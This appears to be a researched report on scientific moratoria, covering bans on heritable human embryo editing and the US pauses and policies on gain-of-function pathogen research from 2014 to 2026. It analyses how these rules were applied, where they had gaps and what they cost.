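China then closed that gap. Since March 2021 its criminal code has made it an offence to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison for the gravest cases. A new civil code that took effect the same year requires medical work on human genes and embryos to respect the law, people's health and ethical standards. In 2024 the science ministry issued ethics guidelines that again ruled out clinical use of heritable genome editing.

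Japan, which had also relied on guidelines, followed on 17 July 2026, when its parliament passed a law that forbids implanting edited embryos in people or animals. Violators face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reports that the law also covers embryos made from eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. Basic research remains legal, but researchers must send the government a plan and wait 60 days before starting, and the government can order changes or stop the work.

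### Did the norm fail, or did China enforce it?

The norm did not prevent the experiment. Three children now carry genetic changes that they may pass to their own children, and no punishment can reverse that. The people who knew about the work in advance disapproved of it but did not stop it.

The response to the experiment looks more like enforcement. Scientists around the world condemned it, the university dismissed He Jiankui, and China punished him and wrote a criminal law that would apply to anyone who did the same. The reaction also seems to have affected others. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos for couples who would otherwise have deaf children. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead.

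But China could only punish an experiment it knew about, and the world learned of this one largely because He Jiankui wanted recognition. He had hired a publicist, recorded videos and prepared a scientific paper. A scientist who wanted only to help one couple might never have been discovered, so the absence of known later cases is modest evidence of compliance. It is stronger evidence that no clinic is selling embryo editing, because a clinic would have to find customers, and its advertisements would also attract reporters and regulators.

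After his release from prison, He Jiankui went back to laboratory work. In 2023 he said that he was working on a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, after more than 2,000 patients had contacted him (NPR, 2023). Stein (2025) reported that he had since gone "from repentant to defiant" and was vowing to resume work on gene-edited babies. If he tried this again in China, prosecutors could charge him under a law that specifically covers it, instead of the law against practising medicine without a licence that they used the first time.

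### The 2019 call for a formal moratorium

In March 2019, four months after the Hong Kong summit, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. They included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two of the main developers of CRISPR, and Françoise Baylis, who later led the survey of national policies.

They proposed that each country promise not to allow any clinical use of heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice and discussed the plan with other countries for perhaps two years, published an assessment of the scientific and medical case, and established that its own society broadly agreed. The promise would be voluntary. Laboratory research and the treatment of existing patients would continue.

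Jennifer Doudna, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Charpentier for CRISPR, declined to sign. She wanted strict regulation that would prevent clinical use until scientists and the public had resolved the open questions. She thought a moratorium had no clear end and offered no route to responsible use, and that the call mostly repeated what scientists had been saying for years. David Baltimore, who had chaired the first two summits, opposed the word "moratorium" because he worried it would lead to fixed rules that would be hard to change as the science advanced.

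Doudna's first objection seems unfair to the proposal, which contained a time limit and a procedure for ending the ban. Both sides agreed that nobody should edit embryos for pregnancies yet, and they mainly disagreed about who should decide when that changes. Under the *Nature* proposal, a country would have to win public agreement before its regulators approved anything. The "translational pathway" that the 2018 summit organisers wanted put more weight on technical standards written by scientists. Critics feared that once these standards were published, companies would treat them as steps to complete.

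Neither approach would have stopped He Jiankui, who was already breaking his own country's rules. Governments did not adopt the *Nature* plan. The American and British science academies set up a commission instead, which concluded in 2020 that no one should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. The commission also described which cases might come first if researchers met that standard.

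### The start-ups of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, for the first time, companies said openly that they wanted to bring embryo editing to market. That summer the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced Manhattan Project, a New York company later renamed Manhattan Genomics. NPR called it the first company to say publicly that it planned to try to create gene-edited babies. Tie, who had briefly been married to He Jiankui, said he had nothing to do with the company and that she wanted to work "in the light, with transparency". Hank Greely, a bioethicist at Stanford, told NPR that moving fast and breaking things was dangerous in reproduction, where "the things you are breaking are babies".

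Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company, was more interested in enhancement. It asked on its website why only the smart should have access to "smart genes". The best funded company was Preventive in San Francisco, which raised about $30 million. Its investors include Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive says it is a research company studying whether editing can safely correct serious genetic diseases.

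Two of these companies soon closed, Bootstrap Bio in late 2025 and Manhattan Genomics a few months after announcing a team of scientific advisers in October. They cited money issues and internal conflict, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Tie blamed a "co-founder conflict" for Manhattan Genomics' closure, which suggests that the money trouble was mainly Bootstrap's. In March 2026 she launched a successor called Origin Genomics. By September it was testing its technology on cells in New York and hoped to prove that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks, according to *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026).

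No regulator appears to have closed either company, and their laboratory plans were largely legal. The budget clause may still have contributed to Bootstrap's money problems, since investors have less reason to fund a company that cannot legally sell its product at home. But the clause did not make funding impossible, since Preventive raised $30 million while it was in force.

The law had a clearer effect on where the companies looked for customers and trial volunteers. Bootstrap's co-founder talked about running trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive was considering work outside the United States, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates is one of the five countries whose prohibitions contain exceptions, but it is unclear whether its exception would cover Preventive's plans.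 Manhattan Genomics said it was campaigning to revise the budget clause. Origin Genomics has promised to operate only in the United States, so it can't start a pregnancy unless Congress changes the law.

None of the companies has shown that its embryo editing is safe enough to use, so it is still unknown whether the rules would hold if one did. CRISPR sometimes cuts DNA in the wrong place, or cuts in the right place but triggers a faulty repair. Newer versions avoid cutting both strands of the DNA. In one recent study on ordinary body cells, researchers reduced unintended insertions and deletions to less than one in every 500 edits. But Dieter Egli, who tests these tools on embryos at Columbia University, told Undark that researchers had not yet studied them extensively in embryos.

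A second problem, called mosaicism, may be harder to solve. The tool can edit some cells of an embryo and miss others, or change them in different ways. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing before it transfers an embryo. Even if those cells look correct, the rest may contain errors that nobody would find until the child was born, or perhaps much later. The science academies' 2020 report found it "difficult to envision" a test that could check every cell without destroying the embryo.

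Estimates of how long the remaining work will take vary widely. Max Berry, a biologist and co-founder of the biotech company Nucleostream, told a conference in Berkeley in June 2025 that a well-funded team could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist in Oregon who later became an adviser to Preventive, guessed three to five years. Three gene-therapy societies estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade".

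These estimates differ partly because Berry was estimating how soon somebody could do it, while the societies were estimating how soon somebody could know that it was safe. The moratorium is most at risk in the years between, when a company could offer a service that works well enough to attract customers but that no careful regulator would approve. That period may be getting closer. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports on new laboratory experiments in which researchers edited human embryos at the single-cell stage.

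### Ten more years, or a regulated path?

The same three societies called for a ten-year global moratorium on 27 May 2025. They represent researchers and companies that mostly work on somatic editing, which changes cells in an existing patient without affecting descendants. They argued that scientists lack the tools to make heritable editing safe and that there is no compelling medical need for it (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They asked governments to strengthen their legal bans and restrict access to the necessary equipment and materials. They wanted institutions to deny funding and academic credit to anyone who pursues unsanctioned work.

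These societies have an interest in the outcome, since a scandal over gene-edited babies could turn the public against their treatments. That is a reason to check their claims, but their claim about safety agrees with the science academies' findings and with what people in the field say about mosaicism.

In November 2025, after reports about the start-ups, the societies repeated the call in more detail. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* asks regulators to prevent medical tourism and says no one should proceed without safety data from several generations of monkeys. Rhesus monkeys take about four years to mature, so such a study could use up most of the ten years even if it began at once. The statement also says heritable editing must remain off-limits until there is robust governance and a compelling medical justification. Ten years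 is therefore a minimum, and the moratorium could last much longer because nobody has defined what would satisfy those conditions.

The 2015 summit's condition of broad public agreement is just as vague. A 2020 Pew Research Center survey found that majorities in all 20 countries it covered approved of changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, and Armstrong posted similar Pew results when he announced his interest in the field. But majorities in 16 of the 20 countries also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Both sides can cite the survey, and no one is responsible for deciding whether broad agreement exists.

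Supporters of a regulated path to heritable editing point first to couples who cannot have a healthy child of their own without it. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and choose one without the faulty gene. That doesn't work if every embryo will inherit the disease, either because both parents have two faulty copies of a gene for a disease such as sickle cell, or because one parent has two copies of a gene that causes disease even as a single copy.

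Such couples are rare. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that embryo editing could help with fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. The academies' report estimated that up to 200 couples in India would be certain to pass on beta thalassemia, a blood disorder, and that in sub-Saharan Africa there might be thousands of couples whose embryos would all have the sickle cell mutations. Embryo screening is a good substitute for most American families, which helps explain why so few have pressed Congress to lift the ban. Screening is less helpful to the African couples, who are also the least likely to be able to afford IVF.

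The better argument for regulation is that it would let the FDA examine the evidence. The budget clause forbids the agency to accept an application, so it can't review a company's data through its usual process or tell the company which tests it would have to pass. A company that wants a review has to look for a regulator in another country, possibly a weaker one. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, defends the clause. He says it has "held a line" and given people time to discuss whether the moratorium should become permanent, though he also thinks scientists are losing interest in that discussion. If they are, editing tools might improve over another ten years without any progress toward a decision.

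Britain has allowed a related technique under regulation since 2015, when Parliament legalised mitochondrial donation, the kind of procedure Zhang took to Mexico. The country's fertility regulator approves each case separately, and doctors in Newcastle reported in July 2025 that eight children had been born through the procedure. The permission has stayed narrow for a decade. But mitochondrial donation is one procedure for one group of diseases, whereas a tool that can correct the sickle cell gene can also edit other genes. Regulators who licensed embryo editing would have to specify which changes count as medicine and defend that list against people who want it to be longer.

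Some of those people have already talked about wider uses. Amato would begin with couples who have no alternative, but she could imagine extending the technique to older women who produce too few embryos to discard any. Berry told the Berkeley conference that editing to prevent disease has little benefit, because screening already works for nearly everyone, and that almost everybody in the room wanted a smarter baby. Experts doubt that editing could produce one, because intelligence depends on many genes and on the environment. But Berry's commercial reasoning is sound, since a licence limited to couples with no alternative would leave American companies competing for fewer than a dozen births a year, and their investors would want a wider licence.

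## What did the 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding stop?

The pause kept federal money from about 11 research projects, some for more than three years, including the bird flu experiments that had started the argument. It did not apply to work funded in other ways, and officials decided that it did not cover disputed coronavirus experiments in Wuhan. The pause was meant to give the government time to write a new policy. The government did write one, but it took more than three years instead of one, and the resulting review examined only four projects.

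### The ferret experiments and the researchers' own pause

News emerged in 2011 that two teams had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one team, at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for both teams' work. H5N1 occasionally infects people but does not pass easily between them. Researchers often use ferrets to study human flu because ferrets and humans have similar respiratory systems, so the results suggested which mutations might let the virus start a human pandemic.

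Supporters thought the research would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early. Critics feared the altered virus could escape from a laboratory, or that somebody could use the published results to make a weapon.

In January 2012 the scientists who did this kind of work on H5N1 agreed among themselves to stop. According to KPBS's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014), their moratorium lasted about a year, and the government adopted extra oversight for certain high-risk flu experiments. The researchers then returned to work, and Kawaoka received government approval for further H5N1 transmission studies. The moratorium was fairly easy to keep because the group was small and set its own terms, including when to resume.

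### Anthrax, smallpox and the terms of the 2014 pause

The second pause followed accidents that did not involve gain-of-function research. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes two of them. In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they thought they had killed, and may have exposed many workers. In July, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room. The CDC had also mishandled a dangerous flu virus. If leading government laboratories could make these mistakes, they or others could make similar ones with a virus that researchers had deliberately made more contagious.

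On 17 October 2014 the White House announced the pause. The Department of Health and Human Services' *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) sets out its scope, which covered projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The test depended on what a researcher could expect before an experiment, because a funder has to decide before anyone knows the result.

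The pause covered every influenza virus, including ordinary seasonal strains. It did not cover computer modelling, work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus, or tests of natural viruses, unless the tests were expected to make the viruses more dangerous.

Whether researchers had to stop depended on how the government funded their work. Contractors had to stop. For researchers with grants, the pause was voluntary, so they could in theory carry on with money they already had, but NIH would not give them new or continuation funding for the paused work. The government also encouraged researchers with no federal money to stop. The published terms contain no penalty for refusing and no way of finding out who had refused.

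The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The pause had no expiry date and would last until the government adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research, which officials hoped to do in less than a year.

### Eighteen projects or twenty-one?

Published counts of the affected projects differ, mostly because they refer to different dates. NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID, first sent 18 letters to 14 institutions. KRCU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) reports that NIH exempted seven studies in December 2014. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022) repeats these early figures of 18 and seven.

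The higher count comes from the end of the pause. In December 2017 NIH's director, Francis Collins, told reporters that the pause had stopped 21 studies and that 10 of them had later received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. GAO also gives 21. HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (November 2014), a set of answers to common questions, had described 18 as an initial figure that might change, and NIH was still questioning grants in 2016.

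Subtracting the exemptions leaves 11 projects in both cases, though not necessarily the same 11. The Congressional Research Service tried in 2025 to determine which projects the government ultimately paused, but could not be certain. It also mentioned "36 initial projects" without explaining the number, which may reflect letters that concerned more than one project.

All of these numbers are small compared with the 1,008 grants that NIAID alone issued in fiscal year 2013 (Shea 2014, *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*).

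### Mice, ferrets and redirected money

Five of the seven early exemptions went to studies that used mice to research MERS, a disease that had killed many people in the Middle East. Ordinary mice were unsuitable for testing MERS drugs and vaccines, so scientists were adapting the virus to make mice ill. The pause covered this work because it applied to any research expected to make the virus more harmful in mammals, including mice. The scientists argued that their changes were unlikely to make the virus more harmful to people. Kanta Subbarao, a NIAID biologist, told a federal advisory board that the pause would stop her from developing such a mouse model during an outbreak.

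Even Thomas Inglesby, a health security expert who had criticised the ferret experiments, thought it reasonable to let the coronavirus work resume, because nobody was trying to make those viruses more contagious in humans. NIH agreed within about two months, so the exemption clause quickly corrected a definition that was too broad.

Some early stop orders covered more work than the pause did. Stacey Schultz-Cherry of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital told the same board that NIH had ordered her to stop projects that included monitoring circulating flu viruses. HHS said in November that such monitoring should continue unless researchers were altering the viruses in ways that made them more dangerous.

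The bird flu researchers waited much longer. Fouchier received stop-work orders. He asked the government to define the experiments of concern more clearly so that he could continue with the rest, but he did not ask for an exemption. Kawaoka had to postpone H5N1 transmission studies that the government had already approved.

The pause did not necessarily push researchers or money out of the field. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) told staff to consider whether a grant holder could switch to experiments outside the pause. HHS's *Research Reviews* records that two flu projects, funded since 2013, kept their awards and spent the paused money on other research. Kawaoka's laboratory used a system with no live virus to look for mutations that help a bird flu enzyme work in mammalian cells. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer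 guidance* reports that when the pause ended, he planned to propose testing those mutations in the virus itself. The safer method was a partial substitute because it could identify promising mutations but not show what they did to a whole virus.

Shea had warned that researchers might leave the field or the work might move to countries with looser rules. Nobody seems to have measured whether either happened, or how many researchers without federal money joined the voluntary halt.

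### Did the pause cover the work in Wuhan?

In 2014 NIH began funding a five-year project on bat coronaviruses run by the New York nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance. Part of the work took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, for which NIH (2022) records awards totalling $749,976.

U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reconstructs how officials applied the pause to this project. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group critical of the research, but it quotes NIH emails that it obtained through a lawsuit. In September 2015, the Wuhan laboratory built two chimeras, which are viruses that combine genetic material from different sources. It inserted spike genes from two newly discovered relatives of the SARS virus into a bat virus called WIV1. Coronaviruses use the spike protein to enter cells. EcoHealth told NIH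 about the chimeras in May 2016, in a progress report that was a month late. It proposed to test them in mice carrying human genes and to build similar chimeras from MERS.

On 28 May 2016, NIAID wrote to EcoHealth that the grant "may include" research subject to the pause (NIAID, 2016). Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's president, replied that the pause did not apply because the chimeras were SARS-like viruses, not SARS. He added that nobody had shown WIV1 to infect people, and he cited an experiment in which a WIV1 spike had made the SARS virus less infectious.

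More than a dozen NIH staff considered his answer by email. Linda Lambert, who headed a NIAID branch, agreed that the SARS-like chimeras were "technically not covered by the pause". She saw more potential for gain of function in the MERS experiments but thought Daszak had promised adequate safeguards. On 7 July NIH told EcoHealth that it could go ahead but had to stop the experiments and notify NIH if a chimera grew more than ten times as well as expected from the original virus.

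A chimera later made the humanised mice much sicker than WIV1 did, and at some points in the experiment it grew more than NIH's limit allowed. NIH (2021) described this as unexpected and unintended. NIH also maintained that the project fell outside the review system that replaced the pause, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected humans.

That last argument fits the later system, which concerned dangers to people, better than the pause, which concerned effects in mammals. NIH's case under the pause has to rest on the 2016 reasoning that the bat viruses were not SARS viruses and that nobody had good reason to expect the chimeras to be worse. Some scientists outside NIH have defended the decision differently, arguing that the experiments did not enhance transmissibility because the original virus could already infect human cells.

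Critics reject both parts of the 2016 reasoning. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, says that NIH approved the work "in clear violation of the Pause" and calls Lambert's reading a deliberate misrepresentation. U.S. Right to Know notes that Daszak left inconvenient evidence out of his letter. He cited a paper published three months earlier but did not mention its conclusion that viruses in the WIV1 group could infect people directly and might spread among them to a limited extent.

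The mouse results cannot settle the dispute, because NIH had to judge the work by what people could reasonably anticipate in July 2016. Its literal reading of "SARS viruses" is possible, but it left out close relatives of SARS that scientists knew less about, which is odd for a rule meant to prevent pandemics. The critics' strongest objection is to the procedure. NIH relied heavily on assurances from EcoHealth, which wanted the money, and asked nobody outside the agency to check them. It also relied on EcoHealth to report any problems. HHS suspended the grant in 2024, partly because EcoHealth had not immediately stopped the work and reported it when the virus exceeded the limit, and later barred the organisation from federal funding.

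None of this shows where COVID-19 came from. The viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source, and both NIH and U.S. Right to Know accept this. Whether NIH was right about the pause doesn't depend on whether the pandemic began in wild animals or with some other laboratory accident.

### The review that replaced the pause

The government's biosecurity advisory board worked on the new policy for about a year and a half, drawing on a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and two public symposia. It reported in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. HHS adopted a review framework, known as P3CO, on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* gives the completion of this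 process as the reason.

P3CO applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning pathogens that had been made more transmissible or more virulent and were likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. The framework was broader than the pause because it was not limited to three kinds of virus, but narrower because it did not cover research that only made a virus more dangerous to mice. It also exempted surveillance and vaccine development.

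A proposal first had to pass ordinary scientific review. The funding agency then decided whether the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" such a pathogen. If so, it referred the proposal to a group of HHS officials, who judged it against eight criteria. Among other things, the potential benefits had to justify the risks, the laboratory had to be able to do the work safely, and there had to be no safer way to answer the same question equally well. The group then advised the agency, which made the final decision.

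Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, called the framework "a small step forward" but saw a weakness in its requirement that no safer method could answer the research question. If a researcher asks whether a particular strain can evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment can answer with certainty, so the proposal will always meet that requirement. He thought such questions were rarely worth asking, because every strain in nature is different.

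The HHS group reviewed four projects. Two were the flu projects whose money NIH had redirected during the pause. The group approved both in 2018 with changes to reduce the risks, and NIAID released the money in 2019. According to HHS, the group found the dangerous parts of the other two, referred to it in 2019 and 2024, unacceptable as proposed. But GAO and the Congressional Research Service had earlier described the 2019 project as acceptable with additional safeguards. All three agree that the work NIH eventually funded did not involve enhanced pandemic pathogens.

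There may have been only four reviews because very few scientists wanted to do such experiments, or because agencies did not refer every proposed experiment for review. Some researchers may also have changed or withdrawn their plans to avoid a review, but the Congressional Research Service found no public data on this.

GAO's 2023 report gives reason to suspect that agencies missed some research that needed review. The HHS group could review only what a funding agency sent it, and HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people could take the phrase to mean that a dangerous pathogen was more likely than not, and others that it was certain. HHS and CDC officials acknowledged that the wording was subjective. NIH officials said it was clear, although NIAID had written its own guidance on how to apply it. The 2014 pause had used the same phrase, so officials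 had years of difficult cases, including Wuhan, to draw on in defining it.

The advisory board also came to think that the framework was too narrow. It warned in a draft report that covering only pathogens that are both highly transmissible and highly virulent "could result in overlooking some research" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*).

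Outsiders could not easily check the reviews either. HHS kept the review group's members secret, partly because staff had received threats. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS agencies shared the outcomes of their risk reviews of pathogen research, and the safeguards they had required, with other federal officials but not with the public. By December 2025, HHS had not carried out GAO's 2023 recommendations on the referral test and the review group. The government was by then rewriting the rules under a 2025 executive order, which led to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

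### The Boston University experiment

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a study in which they had put the spike protein of the Omicron variant into an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The resulting virus killed 80 percent of the mice infected with it, compared with none for Omicron and all for the early strain. Whether the researchers had made a virus more dangerous therefore depended on which parent strain was used for comparison.

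P3CO might not have applied even if everyone had agreed that they had. It covered only proposals for HHS funding, and the university said that it had paid for the experiments itself. Federal grants had helped to develop the tools and methods, but the university said it had no duty to tell NIH about the work beforehand. NIH said it would examine whether its rules applied. Under P3CO, a researcher with several sources of money could thus avoid a review by paying for a disputed experiment with university funds, even while using tools and methods that federal grants had helped to develop. There is no evidence that the Boston team chose its funding for this reason.

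Another federal programme regulates dangerous pathogens regardless of who funds the research, but it covers only those on a list. In 2021 the CDC added chimeras that combine the COVID-19 virus with the original SARS virus. GAO notes that this rule did not cover the Boston chimera because it combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus.

The White House designed its guidance around federal money because it believed the government funded most research of this kind, but officials could not tell GAO how much was privately funded. The advisory board had recommended in 2016 that the government consider ways to oversee such work regardless of who funded it. In early 2023 the board still reported wide gaps, and U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* summarises the board's finding that risky private research happened largely out of sight.

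### Was the pause worth its cost?

The pause achieved its stated aim, since it ended because the government adopted a new policy, not because its supporters lost interest or a deadline passed. Tying its end to that policy helped, because the government could not restart the funding generally until it decided how to review it. But the delay hurt the researchers, while officials had little reason to hurry. The pause lasted 38 months, and the two flu projects did not get their money back until 2019, more than four years after they lost it.

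The losses from the delay are harder to identify. GAO interviewed eight experts for its 2026 report, and seven said that such research had advanced knowledge of pathogens. They split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. The delay therefore probably meant that some knowledge was lost, but the case that it led to deaths is weak. The exemptions limited the damage where the medical need was most urgent, as with MERS.

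The safety benefit is just as uncertain. Eleven fewer projects meant fewer chances for an altered virus to escape, and an escape could have been catastrophic. But nobody knows how likely an escape was, and the pause did not require safer laboratories for the work that continued.

Collins said in 2017 that the new policy was not "a particularly significant change", because NIH had been assessing and funding some of these experiments case by case throughout the pause. Inglesby welcomed the framework but would have liked to see it working before the government lifted the pause. That would have meant reviewing the two flu projects while the pause still applied to everything else, and publishing how the reviewers weighed the risks. Officials might then have discovered before the pause ended that they could not agree on what "reasonably anticipated" meant.

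## What has the wider US ban on dangerous pathogen research done since 2025?

The wider ban has cut off federal funding for at least 40 research projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. The government then took more than 14 months to write the permanent policy that defines what the ban covers. That policy, dated 20 July 2026, has much stronger penalties than the 2014 pause, but it does not prohibit privately funded research. There is no public sign that any suspended project has restarted.

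### The executive order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before a Biden administration policy was due to take effect. That policy, issued a year earlier, was meant to bring reviews of research that could be misused and of enhanced pandemic pathogens into one system. Universities had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

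The order, published as the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern", and in any country without adequate oversight. Within the United States, agencies had to suspend funding for such research until a replacement policy was ready. The order covers research that could have "significant societal consequences" and that seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes:

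- making a pathogen or toxin more harmful
- weakening the body's immune response to it, or the protection a vaccine gives
- making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct pathogen or toxin

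The 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus, whereas this list applies to every pathogen. A lot of ordinary microbiology could fall under it. For example, bacteriologists often grow drug-resistant bacteria to find out which mutations cause the resistance. The phrase about societal consequences could have excluded most of that work, but the order did not define the phrase.

NIH stopped accepting new proposals for dangerous pathogen research two days after the order. On 18 June, it ended support for covered projects in countries of concern or countries with weak oversight, and suspended the rest (*Implementation Update*, 2025). It gave grant holders 12 days to check their own work for anything NIH had missed.

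NIH also refused to consider requests for exceptions, although the order allowed agencies to grant them if they reported them to the White House science office. In 2014, exemptions had soon allowed the MERS mouse studies to resume, but the 2025 suspension had no similar way to correct an overly broad definition.

### Forty suspended projects

Officials disagreed about how to apply the order. Staff at NIAID, the infectious disease institute within NIH, listed projects that might meet the definition and then removed those they judged to be safe. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list. NIH defended him in a statement on X, republished in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. It argued that the pause was temporary and that a final decision on each project would come under the new policy.

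By late July 2025, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C. The group adds that Memoli flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension, citing a letter he sent to the White House that the journal *Science* obtained. NIH's notices about the suspension give no totals, and it is unclear how many of the 172 NIH later suspended.

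Treatment Action Group counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended. NIH had flagged 12 of them under the outcome about resistance to treatment or detection. Most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and some aimed to weaken it. The group also cites a Washington Post report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies NIH's reviewers considered safe.

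Treatment Action Group exists to defend such research, so its view of the risks isn't neutral. But it is right in its main argument that drug-resistant tuberculosis already infects people and that scientists have to study resistant bacteria to learn how to treat it.

The length of the pause weakens NIH's argument for pausing every doubtful project. The order gave the White House science office 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to produce the replacement policy, and the office finished more than ten months late. The order also required a strategy for research without federal funding by 1 November 2025, but in July 2026 the government was still assigning that question to a working group.

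Meanwhile, NIH kept stopping projects. Christopher Brooke, a professor at the University of Illinois, had a grant to study how seasonal flu evolves, research that could help officials choose strains for the annual vaccine. On 25 November 2025, 12 weeks after the missed deadline, NIH told him to stop within 48 hours. His NIH programme officer said the agency had ended the grant in case the coming guidelines covered his work. Brooke said in The Daily Illini's *UI researcher loses grant funding amid NIH shakeup* (2026) that NIH had punished him for "violating guidelines that don't exist".

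Brooke's team chose strains that circulated about 15 years ago because many people probably still have some immunity to them. The health department had not previously considered these viruses dangerous enough to regulate strictly. This is a good but incomplete argument, since younger children were never exposed to those strains and a flu virus can evolve to escape immunity. A reviewer could have asked Brooke how he would manage that risk, but he says NIH refused to let him change the parts it objected to. During the 2014 pause, by contrast, NIH let two flu projects switch to other work.

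The case may also have made NIH staff more cautious. The Daily Illini, citing *Science*, reports that NIH director Jay Bhattacharya was displeased that an NIH division had not flagged Brooke's study that summer. In December, staff learned that the division's acting director, John Beigel, was being replaced. Officials who saw this would have had good reason to flag any project that looked doubtful.

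### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turned the temporary suspension into a permanent ban on federal funding. The policy keeps the order's seven outcomes with a few changes. One change expands the outcome about susceptibility to include animals and plants. Another covers research with "a substantial risk of achieving" an outcome, as well as research that seeks or achieves it, which makes it harder for a scientist to defend a project by arguing that a dangerous result was foreseeable but not the aim.

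Research that meets one of the seven descriptions is still allowed unless it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these as substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security, the environment or a similar critical system. Its examples include an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system cannot function properly, and trade losses in an important farm commodity.

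Defining "significant" as "substantial" clarifies little, but the examples suggest a high threshold. Many of the suspended tuberculosis studies would probably fall below it, because an escaped resistant strain would often resemble strains that already infect people. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to treatments and vaccines against the possible harm, so even the prohibition involves some judgement about benefits.

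The policy counts creating mirror organisms as making a pathogen more harmful. Mirror organisms are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise them and that natural predators could not control their numbers. Nobody is known to have made one, so this part of the ban has little effect on researchers for now. But the policy does not define "mirror organism", so it is unclear how far a scientist may go in making the components.

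A separate category covers "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the outcomes but does not clearly meet the definition. Agencies may fund this research only after a single government-wide body has reviewed it to make sure that it isn't dangerous gain-of-function research. The 2017 framework, by contrast, let officials approve a dangerous experiment because of its benefits. The new policy might well prohibit the two flu projects they approved that way.

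It is hard to tell which research is prohibited and which is reviewable. Under the policy, research has "the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not define the "substantial risk" that makes research prohibited. Officials may have the same trouble with this term as they had with "reasonably anticipated" under the earlier rules.

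### From attestation to penalty

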